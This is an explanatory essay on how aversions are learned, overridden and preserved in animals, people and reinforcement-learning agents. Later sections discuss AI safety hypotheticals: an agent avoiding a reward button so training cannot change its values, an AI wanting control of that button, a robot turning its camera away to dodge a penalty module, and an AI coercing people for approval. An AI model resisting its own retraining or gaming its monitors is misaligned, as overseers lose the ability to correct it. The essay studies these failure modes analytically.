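Chili burns because it contains capsaicin, which activates the same nerve receptors as painful heat. Most people dislike it at first, but many of them later eat it every day. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied this change in a Mexican village and in the United States. They reported in 1980 that regular chili eaters were slightly less sensitive to the burn than other people, but that the difference was too small to explain their enjoyment, and that they had come to like much the same sensation other people dislike.

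Many chili eaters want the burn itself and find food bland without it. In that respect their aversion has changed, rather than being suppressed or outweighed. For someone who eats chili only for the flavour, or to impress friends, those reasons may outweigh the burn.

Rozin and Schiller considered several explanations. One is that people enjoy a danger they know to be harmless, as they do on a roller coaster. Another is that the body reacts against the pain and people come to enjoy this reaction. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* describes related evidence from volunteers who received painful heat that stopped abruptly. They felt relief, which was weaker than the pain but increased as the pain did.

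In both explanations, something of the old aversion remains. A roller coaster is exciting because part of the rider responds as if the fall were real, and relief requires something unpleasant first. Like Erofeeva's dogs, chili eaters have changed their response to a painful stimulus only in one part of the body and within a certain range of intensity. A person who loves hot food gets no pleasure from rubbing an eye after chopping chilies, and may still find an unusually hot pepper unbearable.

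### Rats that seek a shock

One way to override pain is to make an animal want its source. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a mild shock when touched. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. In some rats, they used optogenetics to switch on cells in the central amygdala with a laser whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

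Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the rod a few times on the first day and then stayed away, averaging fewer than two shocks per session over three days. Rats that received stimulation of all types of central amygdala cell averaged about 14, even though the researchers removed any rat that reached 20. Stimulating only the cells with D1 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor, had the same effect. These rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod about ten times in 20 minutes. In the first session, control rats spent about two minutes kicking bedding towards the rod, a defence against threats, while the stimulated rats did so for only about 13 seconds.

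The shocks still seemed to hurt the stimulated rats, which often jerked a paw or their mouth away from the rod and then came back to it. On the fourth day the researchers turned the laser off but left the shocks on. The number of shocks fell almost at once, to about three per session in rats with general stimulation and about two in rats with D1 stimulation. On the fifth day they turned the laser back on, and both groups again took more than 11 shocks.

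The speed of the drop suggests that the rats knew throughout that the rod was painful. If they had lost their aversion, they would have needed new experience to regain it. Instead, the aversion controlled their behaviour as soon as the competing attraction disappeared, as expected if the attraction had only outweighed it. The attraction had little lasting effect. On the fourth day, rats with D1 stimulation behaved like controls, though rats with general stimulation still took slightly more shocks than controls did.

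Wanting the laser does not seem to explain why the rats accepted the shocks. In a separate test, some rats never worked to switch the laser on, yet they still went to the rod repeatedly. Any rat could also have had the stimulation without the shock by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did.

Nguyen and Berridge go further and suggest that the shocks added to the attraction, because stimulation did not draw rats to a similar rod that gave no shocks. But control rats touched this harmless rod about 26 times in a session, more than the stimulated rats did. With so much ordinary curiosity, and only four control rats, the test could easily have missed an attraction caused by the stimulation. If the shocks did contribute, the pain would have added to the motive for approaching the rod rather than merely being outweighed by it. The rats might even have wanted the rod while disliking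 every shock. The researchers see this as a model of addiction, in which people can intensely want something they no longer enjoy.

### Override by choice, and where it stops

People can choose to feel pain even without hunger, training or a laser. Nguyen and Berridge describe a study by Wilson and colleagues in which volunteers received a sample shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that delivered the shock. Several pressed it once or twice, and one person pressed it 190 times. Most of those who pressed it probably still disliked the shock but were curious or found boredom worse. The person who took 190 shocks probably didn't dislike them all.

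*When knowledge hurts* reports that people will also accept pain in return for information they can't use. One interpretation is that uncertainty is itself unpleasant, and they accept the pain to relieve it. Here too, people seem to weigh the pain against a gain, though the gain may look trivial to others.

More demanding goals can sustain an override for much longer. Endurance runners keep going for hours through pain that would normally make them stop. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners on hunger strike refused food until they died, after 46 to 73 days. Hunger often fades after the first few days of a fast, so the later weeks of a strike may not be a constant struggle against appetite.

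Almost nobody can do the same with the urge to breathe. James Parkes reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that healthy people appear unable to hold their breath until they lose consciousness. They take an involuntary breath first, at a breakpoint that varies a good deal. Extra oxygen or a deep breath beforehand delays the breakpoint, but low oxygen and high carbon dioxide don't fully explain it. In a 1954 experiment, people who had just reached the breakpoint took a few breaths of a gas mixture that did not restore their blood gases to normal. They could then hold their breath again for a while, so the movement of breathing must have brought some relief by itself.

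Parkes argues that the brain's breathing rhythm continues while a person holds their breath, and that the person prevents it from moving the chest. This is suppression in the strict sense, and it eventually fails. No reflex can end a hunger strike in the same way, because eating requires a sequence of voluntary actions. The limit on an override may therefore depend more on whether the body can perform the opposing action by itself than on how unpleasant the aversion feels.

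The breakpoint can still fail to protect someone. A swimmer who breathes hard before a dive removes carbon dioxide from the blood, which delays the urge to breathe but adds little oxygen. The swimmer can then lose consciousness underwater before the urge becomes irresistible.

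## Why do some aversions outlast the danger?

An aversion can also fail by lasting too long. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever whenever it hears a warning, because pressing prevents a shock. If the experimenter disconnects the shock, the rat still hears the warning, presses the lever and feels no shock, just as before. As *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* points out, a rat that avoids every shock can't discover that the shocks have stopped.

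### Dogs that kept jumping

In a classic experiment published in 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had earlier come before a strong electric shock. They then turned the shock off for good. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, reports that the dogs kept jumping without any change for all 200 of the trials that followed.

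Animals that can't avoid a shock learn that it has stopped much sooner than animals that can. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, notes that when a signal has come before an unavoidable shock to the leg, an animal stops lifting its leg at the signal within a few sessions of the shock's removal. Avoidance can also fade quickly if the original shock was weak and the signal came long before it.

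Solomon's team blocked the jump with a sheet of glass. The dogs stopped trying to jump while the glass was in place but still jumped when it was absent. Another experimenter kept animals on the once-dangerous floor for a few minutes without a shock, and they soon stopped avoiding it, although this method later failed for other experimenters. The most effective procedure let dogs make their avoidance response but left the signal on until they had gone ten seconds without repeating it. These dogs stopped avoiding after four sessions, or 46 trials.

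### Is fear behind the jumping?

The leading explanation of avoidance at the time was O. Hobart Mowrer's two-factor theory. It holds that an animal first learns to fear the warning through Pavlovian association with the shock, then learns an action that turns the warning off. The relief from fear rewards that action, which explains how the animal can learn even on trials when no shock arrives.

Solomon's dogs were a problem for the theory that relief from fear rewards avoidance. Every buzzer without a shock should have weakened the fear, and without fear there would have been no relief to reward the jump. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review, counts this among the strongest criticisms of the theory. Also, about ten trials after training, the dogs were jumping before their bodies showed any sign of fear, so relief could hardly have been the reward. Most kept jumping long after those signs had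 disappeared.

Solomon and Wynne tried to repair the theory with a principle they called anxiety conservation. A quick jump prevents fear from developing, and fear that doesn't develop can't extinguish. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same property. They also suggested that learning from a severe shock is partly irreversible, since other dogs' hearts had reacted to an old warning for months or even years after the last shock.

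Anxiety conservation explains why the fear survives, but not what keeps rewarding the jump. Without relief from fear as a reward, the dogs should have jumped later and later until the fear returned, and then sooner again. Melzack mentions no such cycle.

In 1973 Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed an explanation that doesn't require fear. The animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. By jumping every time, it confirms what it expects from jumping but never tests what it expects from staying. The greedy agent in the shortcut problem is stuck for the same reason.

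On its own, this account predicts that avoidance will last forever, but sometimes it fades. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received shocks they couldn't avoid. The experimenters then gave them a way to avoid the shocks and switched the shocks off at the same time. For the first 20 trials, the rodents still avoided faster and faster. After about 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. One likely reason is that avoiding takes a little effort and animals don't time it perfectly. An animal that occasionally leaves late finds that nothing happens, and it saves effort by leaving later still. Solomon's dogs might also have stopped eventually, since 200 trials may not have been enough.

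Avoidance can also become a habit. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* distinguishes animals that keep avoiding because they are still afraid from those that continue after their fear has extinguished. In a habitual avoider, the aversion has in effect moved from a value estimate into the policy, so correcting the estimate does little to reduce avoidance. Some animals also relapse easily. Rats of the anxious Wistar-Kyoto strain avoided less by the end of each extinction session but avoided again on the first trial of the next. Housing them in pairs sped up extinction within a session, but they still avoided on the first trial.

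### People who can press a button

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, tested the central mechanism in people. Volunteers learned that certain stimuli would be followed by an electric shock unless they pressed a button. The experimenters then presented one of the stimuli without shocks, and let only some volunteers keep using the button. Those volunteers kept more of their belief that the stimulus was dangerous than the others did.

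A safety signal can protect a fear in the same way. In *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty presented a feared stimulus without shocks but alongside a second stimulus that people had learned to associate with safety. When the feared stimulus later appeared alone, people again expected a shock and their skin reacted to it.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that a safety signal can preserve a fear after the danger has gone. If the feared stimulus has a weight of 1 and the safety signal has a weight of -1, the two add up to zero. The person expects no shock and gets none, so there is no error and neither weight changes. A safety signal with a weight of -0.5 protects the fear only partly. Both weights fall by 0.25 before learning stops, which leaves the fear at 0.75.

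Later experiments on safety behaviour have had inconsistent results. One explanation is that the behaviour preserves a fear only if the person believes it makes harm impossible. In both experiments reported in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, behaviour that completely ruled out the threat prevented people from learning that the threat had gone.

Incomplete avoidance may also explain a negative result in rats. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, being able to avoid a shock by climbing onto a platform did not impair the animals' later extinction. But by the end of two days' training, they spent only 70–75% of the tone on the platform. A shock could have reached them during the rest, so they were still getting evidence about whether the tone meant danger.

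*Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) found that people can also keep avoiding something after their fear of it is extinguished, when avoiding it takes almost no effort. Pressing a button just in case is a reasonable precaution when it is that easy, so this persistence might not involve much aversion.

### Giving up money to avoid a triangle

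Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig (2022), in *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, increased the downside of avoidance. They showed 80 people an orange triangle several times. It usually ended in an unpleasant electric shock for half of them and a harmless tone for the other half.

Each participant then made 324 choices between two options. One paid 25 cents and guaranteed that the triangle wouldn't appear. The other paid between 28 cents and 2.50 euros, but carried a stated chance, from 0% to 100%, that the triangle would appear. Nobody told the participants that the shocks had ended.

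People who had received shocks took the larger reward on 63.6% of trials, compared with 84.3% for the tone group. The two groups differed clearly only when the chance of seeing the triangle was 45% or more. Larger rewards reduced avoidance. The triangle also lost some of its effect over time. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the shock group took the larger reward 54% of the time in the first round of choices and 71% in the sixth.

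The participants gave up only hypothetical money. But both groups faced the same prices, and the group that had learned to fear the triangle gave up more than the other group.

A lack of evidence can't fully explain their avoidance. Most participants took the larger reward fairly often, so they repeatedly saw the triangle without a shock, yet their fear faded slowly. Recordings of their mouse movements suggest that the fear also influenced each decision earlier and more strongly than the reward did. The chance of seeing the triangle began to affect the cursor's path about an eighth of a second before the size of the reward did, and its peak effect was more than three times as strong. One person in the shock group took the small reward every time, so they never saw the triangle again and learned nothing more about it.

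### The hot stove effect

The same problem affects any learner that chooses what to sample. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They argue that an apparent dislike of risk or change in a person or an organisation may come from repeating what has worked and dropping what hasn't.

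A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent with no initial aversion can stay at home for 0 points or try an option that gives 1 or -1 with equal probability, so both choices are worth the same on average. The agent estimates the option's value by averaging the results so far, and it keeps trying the option until that average falls below zero.

Half of these agents lose on the first try and stop with an estimate of -1. Another eighth win once, lose twice, and stop with an estimate of -1/3. About 92% have stopped by the 99th try. They all stop eventually, because a running total that moves up or down by 1 at random is certain to reach -1. Every agent ends up underrating the option, because an agent that overrates it keeps trying it, which corrects the estimate.

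Bad luck alone can produce a lasting aversion to something harmless. An agent with an installed aversion is in this position before it has tried anything. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the bias can appear even if the agent never completely stops sampling the option. If it just samples an option less often when it thinks the option is worse, it still corrects underestimates more slowly than overestimates.

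### Ways out of the trap

An agent loses an outdated aversion if evidence reaches it despite its low estimate of what it avoids. Forced exposure is the most direct way to provide that evidence, and it worked in mice that learned behind a barrier to ignore an expanding shadow. It works less well on an old habit. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned over 8 or 20 days to avoid a shock, signaled by a tone, by moving to a platform. They then heard the tone without shocks for four days while a barrier blocked the platform. At the end, the rats trained for 20 days still froze more than those trained for 8, and their avoidance persisted.

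Random exploration also works, but it is slow (about 800 trips in the shortcut problem) and dangerous if the hazard is real. Watching others is safer. In the 1960s, Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children who were afraid of dogs another child playing happily with one, and many of the fearful children became more willing to approach dogs. This only helps if some of the others don't share the aversion, and there may be no such individuals if the whole species evolved it.

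Rewards can also lead an agent out. In the shortcut problem, the agent values crossing at -20 and the long way at 6, so someone would have to pay it just over 26 points to cross. If it keeps the payment separate from its estimate of the route, the payment it needs after $n$ safe crossings is

$$30(0.9)^n-4$$

The extra reward needed to get the agent to cross falls to 6.5 points after ten crossings and to zero after twenty. The extra rewards total about 184 points, and they outweigh the aversion at first and eventually erase it. If the aversion were instead a penalty in the primary reward, the agent would always need extra reward to cross.

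### Refusing an experience in order to stay the same

All of these agents stay away because they expect something bad. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent with enough foresight would also avoid some experiences it expects to be highly rewarding, because the reward would change what it cares about.

The essay starts from the idea that, during training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot develops tendencies to do with rubbish because the button reinforced them. Later it becomes clever enough to understand the button and considers pressing it. It predicts that doing so would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then put away less rubbish. This outcome is bad by its present standards, so it leaves the button alone. Many people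 refuse addictive drugs for a similar reason, even if they expect to enjoy them.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they typically assume that it tries every action often enough. A person who learned under those conditions would eventually travel across the world for cocaine. Turner answers that real agents don't explore like that. The robot resembles Solomon's dogs in that neither tries the action that would change its behaviour. But unlike the dogs, which were mistaken about the danger, the robot may be right about the button.

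If the argument is sound, it should also apply to aversions. Someone who hates cruelty might turn down a job they expect would harden them to it.

But this protection requires the agent to predict how experience will change it, which a young agent can't do. Turner accepts that a robot might press the button by accident early in training and become more likely to press it again. The essay's solution is for the designer to keep the button out of reach until the robot understands the consequences, as parents would keep cocaine away from a baby. Gradual change is also hard to foresee. Each crossing in the shortcut problem closes only a tenth of the gap, so an agent that considered crossings one at a time might never notice a threat to its aversion.

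The agent must also want to keep the aversion. People with a phobia of spiders sometimes pay a therapist to expose them to spiders because they expect the experience to change them.

Finally, the agent needs control over its own training data. In reinforcement learning it has some, because training can directly reward only the actions it takes. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes it wouldn't endorse. A language model has no such control when its developers fine-tune it on examples they have chosen, because it can't skip an example even if it predicts the effect well.

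## Does a separate fear module protect an artificial agent's aversion?

Storing fear in a separate module can stop rewards from overwriting an agent's memory of pain, but the agent may still stop acting on that memory. In the main design researchers have tested, fear loses influence as the agent's surroundings become predictable, even if they stay dangerous.

An ordinary Q-learner combines reward and punishment in a single number, so a large enough reward can offset any amount of harm. Alternatively, a second learner can track only punishment and produce a separate fear signal like the one in the shortcut problem, with the weight $\omega$ as its gate.

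### Two learners and a gate

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, describe a model of this kind, which they call Pavlovian avoidance learning. Its general learner uses the same rule as the agent in the shortcut problem. On each step it receives a total reward $R$, which is negative if the step hurts. The fear learner receives only the pain, $p=\max(0,-R)$, and learns how much pain to expect from each state:

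$$V_p(s)\leftarrow V_p(s)+\alpha\,[\,p+\gamma V_p(s')-V_p(s)\,]$$

This fear value belongs to a place, not to an action. It affects behaviour by making withdrawal more attractive. The agent scores each action as

$$(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s)\ \text{ if } a \text{ is a withdrawal},\qquad (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)\ \text{ otherwise}$$

It then picks an action at random, with better odds for higher scores.

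A short calculation shows how strong a given weight is. Suppose that going ahead brings a gain $G$ and a pain $P$, that withdrawing is worth $W$, and that the fear learner expects the full $P$. Going ahead scores higher when

$$G-\frac{P}{1-\omega}>W$$

The general learner already counts the pain once. Adding fear makes it count $1/(1-\omega)$ times, which is twice at $\omega=0.5$ and ten times at $\omega=0.9$.

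The weight can be constant, or it can follow the agent's uncertainty. In the flexible version, the agent keeps a running average $\Omega$ of how wrong its predictions have been, whether the surprise was good or bad:

$$\Omega\leftarrow(1-\alpha_\Omega\alpha)\,\Omega+\alpha_\Omega\alpha\,|\delta|,\qquad \omega=\min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

Here $\delta$ is the general learner's latest prediction error, $\alpha_\Omega$ sets how quickly the average changes, and $\kappa$ converts surprise into fear. An agent in an unfamiliar place makes large errors, so it acts cautiously. As its predictions improve, the general learner takes over.

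Only part of this fear is installed. The designer decides what counts as pain and which actions count as withdrawal, but the fear value of every place starts at zero. In the simulations the average surprise also starts at zero, so the agent has no extra protection on its first step and cannot fear anything until it has been hurt.

### Fear in a grid world

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model on a grid where an agent had to travel from one corner to a goal in the opposite one. The goal gave a reward of 1, each painful square gave a penalty of 0.1, and 10% of moves went sideways by accident. They measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 trips and efficiency by the total number of steps, averaging both over ten runs.

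| Fear weight | How many times pain counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1.1 | Safer than no fear, but less safe than 0.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2 | The safest fixed weight, but slower to reach the goal |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 10 | Poor on both safety and efficiency |
| Flexible, settling at 0.42 | 1.7 once settled | Nearly as safe as 0.5 and much more efficient |

Too much fear made the agent less safe because a trip ended only when it found the goal, and a very frightened agent wandered for so long that it accumulated extra pain. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because at $\omega=0.9$ it shrinks differences between the general learner's values to a tenth of their size, so the agent chooses more randomly among moves that fear doesn't affect.

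The flexible weight stopped at 0.42 because the accidental sideways moves kept causing errors in the agent's predictions, however much it learned. With $\kappa=6.5$, that weight corresponds to an average error of about 0.065.

This is good evidence that a flexible gate can work, but weaker evidence that it works because it is flexible. The researchers searched for the values of $\alpha_\Omega$ and $\kappa$ that gave the best balance in each environment, and they claim only that some such values exist. In this grid they compared the tuned gate with only three fixed weights, and a fixed weight of 0.42 would have been a stronger comparison.

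They used a T-shaped maze to show the drawback of constant fear. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but even the safest path to the right caused at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear reached the two rewards about equally often. As the fixed fear weight rose, the agent sampled the right arm less and learned less about the route to the larger reward. At $\omega=0.5$, the pain counts as at least 1, which cancels the larger reward.

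Mahajan and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because the agent limits its losses by turning down gains that require immediate harm. Whether they are right depends on what the pain represents. If it represents damage that could destroy a robot, the agent is sensible to give up the larger reward. If 0.5 measures all of the harm, the agent makes the same kind of mistake as an animal that avoids a harmless place and so never learns that it is safe.

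In another maze with three routes, raising the fixed weight reduced pain up to about 0.7. Above that, the agent could suffer more pain and take more steps. The researchers suggest that a constantly high weight could model some forms of anxiety. They also propose that in anxiety and chronic pain, the fault may be a gate that doesn't close when the world becomes predictable, in which case treatment should help people recognise what they can control.

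### Jellyfish that give shocks

To find out whether people have such a gate, the team put 28 volunteers in virtual reality for 240 trials. On each trial a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the volunteer had to touch it or pull back. For two of the colours, the right choice led to an electric shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. The other two gave shocks half the time whatever the volunteer did, but halfway through the session they began to follow the same rule as the first two. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Guessing would have led to about 120, and always choosing correctly to about 66.

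If fear biases people towards withdrawal, they should pull back from some jellyfish they ought to touch, and they should be slow to touch and quick to withdraw. If uncertainty controls this bias, the bias should weaken once all four jellyfish become controllable. None of these effects was statistically significant when measured directly. The researchers attribute this to noise, since a mistaken withdrawal could come from fear or from a volunteer trying something out.

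They then compared four models of the choices, using a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. The model with a flexible fear weight scored best, both for the choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. Adding a general tendency to touch, unrelated to fear, gave the largest improvement, and changing the fear weight from fixed to flexible gave the second largest.

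So the evidence for a gate in people depends on a pattern that appeared in a statistical model but not in simpler measures. Because uncertainty only ever fell during the session, anything else that declined with time, such as the sting of repeated shocks, could also explain this pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include jellyfish that become less predictable. They also recorded sweating and brain activity, which might have shown fear more directly, but the volunteers' movements spoiled the recordings.

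### Would one learner do as well?

Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single learner with a higher sensitivity to punishment might behave like their simulated agents. The calculation above suggests that if fear makes pain count $1/(1-\omega)$ times as much, a designer could get much the same choices by multiplying every punishment by that number and leaving out the fear learner.

The two designs differ in two ways. A flexible weight changes the multiplier as the agent learns, although a designer could vary a single learner's sensitivity in the same way. The fear learner also favours particular actions. In the jellyfish task, every outcome is a shock or nothing, so greater sensitivity would magnify the values of touching and withdrawing alike without favouring either. If a future experiment directly showed a bias towards withdrawal, that would be some evidence of a separate system in people.

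The researchers prefer two systems mainly for biological reasons. Brain scans have not reliably linked punishment sensitivity to particular regions, whereas the regions involved in Pavlovian fear, such as the amygdala, are well known. This suggests that brains have a separate fear system, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to build one into an artificial agent.

### Can reward erase the fear?

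One reason to use a separate fear module might be durability. Mahajan and colleagues describe the fear value as a separate memory that greater rewards cannot erase. This is correct in the narrow sense that the fear learner doesn't receive positive rewards, so finding a prize of 1,000 has the same effect on it as finding nothing.

Even so, the fear can disappear in several ways. Visits without pain weaken it, just as safe crossings raise a low starting estimate. This happens whether the hazard has gone or the agent has only been lucky.

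A reward can also hide pain from the fear learner if the two arrive on the same step. The model calculates pain from the sum of the two, so a pain of 5 and a reward of 12 give a total of 7, and the step registers as painless. This didn't happen in the grid because the goal and the painful squares were in different places. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the fear learner its own pain sensor.

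The gate is a bigger weakness. Suppose the shortcut now brings a pain of 5, followed on the next step by a prize of 12, while the long way is still worth 6. A general learner that knows these values scores the shortcut at 7 and takes it. Now suppose the fear value at the fork starts at 5 and the weight at 0.5, and the long way counts as withdrawal. The pain then counts as 10, so the shortcut is worth only 2 and the agent stays away. For simplicity, assume the agent always takes the action with the higher score and updates its fear and surprise once per trip.

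The agent prefers the shortcut once the weight falls below 1/6. With the settings from the grid, the weight shrinks by 6% on every trip that goes as expected, so it falls below 1/6 after 18 trips even if the fear value never changes. But the fear value also falls, because it predicts the pain that the agent will actually suffer, and an agent that keeps taking the long way suffers none. With both effects, the agent comes to prefer the shortcut after only eight uneventful trips.

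The agent then keeps crossing. Each crossing hurts exactly as much as the general learner expected, so no surprise reopens the gate. The fear value climbs back towards 5 while the weight keeps falling towards zero. Eventually the agent remembers the pain accurately and takes the shortcut every time.

The avoidance is only suppressed, so it can return if the weight rises. Moving the prize could raise the weight, because the agent's predictions would then fail. A pleasant surprise can also raise it, because the gate responds to the size of a surprise, not its direction. In the grid, finding the goal for the first time can raise the weight by as much as 0.39, about ten times as much as a first painful square does.

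A gate based on surprise therefore protects an agent better from unpredictable dangers than from predictable ones. A designer could set a minimum weight, but that only raises the prize needed to overcome the aversion. With a minimum of 0.2, the pain of 5 always counts as at least 6.25 while the agent expects it, so a prize of 12 is never enough but a prize of 13 is.

### Robots that avoid losing their position

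Two engineering papers from 2026 draw on this work to steer simulated robots. In both, four robots search for a radio transmitter on a 24-by-36 grid. Satellite positioning fails in some areas, which makes the transmitter harder to locate. The robots receive a penalty for entering those areas and a bonus for going through openings that lead to a clear view of the transmitter.

*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared robots with and without a Pavlovian component over 60 simulation runs. Robots with the component found good routes much sooner and kept a safe distance from the areas without positioning. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in robots that can also plan ahead. Planning robots without the component still found the transmitter,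 but their routes brushed against an area without positioning.

Shan and colleagues' design differs from Mahajan's in ways that affect how long an aversion would last. Its Pavlovian bias has a fixed weight, so it doesn't weaken as the robot grows more certain. But the design lacks the separate memory of punishment that was supposed to make fear durable. The value behind the bias comes from the total reward, which adds good and bad outcomes together, and the strength of the push away from a bad area is the absolute size of that value. The push therefore disappears where good and bad prospects cancel out, and it is strong where prospects are very good, even if there is no danger.

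Shan and colleagues also assume that the robots have already learned which features of the map are warnings. Both papers measure how quickly the robots learn and which routes they take, but neither tests whether the avoidance would survive a later change in the rewards.

### A teacher that doesn't learn

In all these models, the agent learns the fear, so the fear can change. A more durable design would include circuitry that learning doesn't change. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises a theory of this kind by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

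The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. According to Byrnes, it starts from scratch, like a neural network with random weights. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and its circuits are largely a product of evolution. It supplies the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. It can also act by itself, which is useful when a single mistake could be fatal, because a reflex works on the first encounter.

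Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise an expanding dark shape, but the genes don't determine in advance which of its cells will do so, and therefore can't connect those cells to an escape response. The response needs a cruder detector elsewhere, in the superior colliculus, where the wiring is predictable. On this view, having two visual systems lets the cortex keep learning without disconnecting the detector from the escape response.

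In this scheme, Mahajan's fear value would be part of the learning subsystem. Only the definition of pain and the choice of withdrawal actions would be fixed.

Fixed circuitry can protect a learned aversion by teaching it again. Suppose a detector sends a fear signal of 20 whenever it senses a hazard, and the learned estimate has drifted to zero while the agent was training on something else. At a learning rate of 0.1, seven detections restore half of the fear and 22 restore 90%. If the detector responds to the sight of the hazard, the agent can relearn without getting hurt, which a Q-learner with a penalty for crossing cannot do. (In a related design for deep networks, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, use a fear memory trained on a few examples to penalise an agent as it nears danger.)

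The same circuitry can also remove a fear. Byrnes gives the example of the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy was terrified of heights. A teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder until the fear went away, after about 15 minutes, and he then enjoyed working up there. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem usually follows the learned prediction of danger, but overrides it when the alarm has lasted a long time and no harm has come. The override calms the body, and the learned prediction then changes to match. Byrnes says this is speculative. If it is right, a fixed steering subsystem doesn't always preserve a fear, because its rules also determine when the learner should stop being afraid.

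The teacher may not be completely fixed either, since learning in mice can strengthen inhibition of the inborn escape circuit. An engineer could improve on evolution here by putting the detector in software that training can't modify.

### Where a fixed module fails

A detector that never learns can't correct its mistakes. The mouse's alarm responds to a disc on a screen because it detects a shape, not a hawk. Such a detector is good enough for some hazards. Byrnes notes that a simple classifier can already tell whether a sound is human speech, and a robot could use something similar to notice a person nearby. An aversion to fraud is much harder to build this way, because fraud has no characteristic shape or sound. The steering subsystem doesn't represent debt or reputation unless another mechanism connects it to what the learner knows.

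Understanding what its designers want doesn't by itself motivate an agent to do it. Byrnes points out that some people with psychopathic traits can explain what honesty requires without feeling any motivation to be honest. An agent might likewise learn exactly what its designers meant by a crude penalty and still avoid only the penalty.

The module also fails in situations that are new to it. A fixed signal can mark an outcome as bad once it happens, but before the agent tries a new plan, it must rely on its learned values. It judges the plan by the parts it already knows, and these can be harmless even when the whole plan is harmful. Byrnes argues that this problem is especially serious for an intelligent agent, whose usefulness comes largely from having new ideas. The module corrects the agent only after the harm has happened, and only if the module detects the harm and the agent survives.

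More training doesn't solve this and can create a different problem. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, with a fixed reward function continually shaping its motivations. If this continues long enough, those motivations can match the reward function too well, including its errors. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, the AI might kidnap people and force them to approve. Stopping earlier would leave mistakes in the AI's motivations that training had not yet corrected.

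A capable learner can also change what the module senses. If a robot is penalized for seeing broken glass, it could clean up the glass or turn its camera away, and either action stops the penalty. If the robot learns to turn its camera away, the module still works and the penalty for seeing glass is unchanged, but the module no longer detects the glass. Locking the module's code against training doesn't prevent this, because turning the camera doesn't alter the code.

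One response is to let the module monitor the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, so that it could penalise the plan to turn the camera away before the robot carried it out. Byrnes considers rewards based on an agent's thoughts essential for the brain-like AI he has in mind, and thinks that human social instincts partly depend on them. But the module would have to recognise the plan among representations that the learner builds and keeps changing. A detector that interprets them correctly today may misinterpret them after more training, which is the problem that separate senses were supposed to avoid.

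## Why would evolution build aversions that can be overridden?

An animal that retreated from every possible danger would be safe, but it would lose food, mates and time whenever the danger wasn't real. Natural selection should favour an overridable aversion only if the food, mates and time it saves outweigh the occasional disaster.

Suppose a cue, such as a dark shape overhead, signals real danger with probability $p$. Ignoring a real danger costs $L$, and retreating from a harmless cue costs $G$. An animal with an absolute aversion always retreats, so it loses only on false alarms, an average of $(1-p)G$ per cue. An animal with an overridable aversion learns to judge which cues are dangerous, and it misjudges a fraction $e$ of them. Its average loss is

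$$peL+(1-p)eG$$

Suppose the cue is dangerous one time in ten, a needless retreat causes a loss of 1, and the learner misjudges 5% of cues. The absolute aversion then causes an average loss of 0.9 per cue. If a missed danger causes a loss of 100, the overridable aversion is better, with an average loss of 0.545. If a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000, the overridable aversion's average loss is 5.045, more than five times that of the absolute one.

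The two do equally well when a missed danger is about 171 times as bad as a needless retreat, because the odds are 171 to 1 that this learner is right when it judges a cue to be safe. Those odds are good enough if a missed danger is as bad as 100 needless retreats, but not if it is as bad as 1,000.

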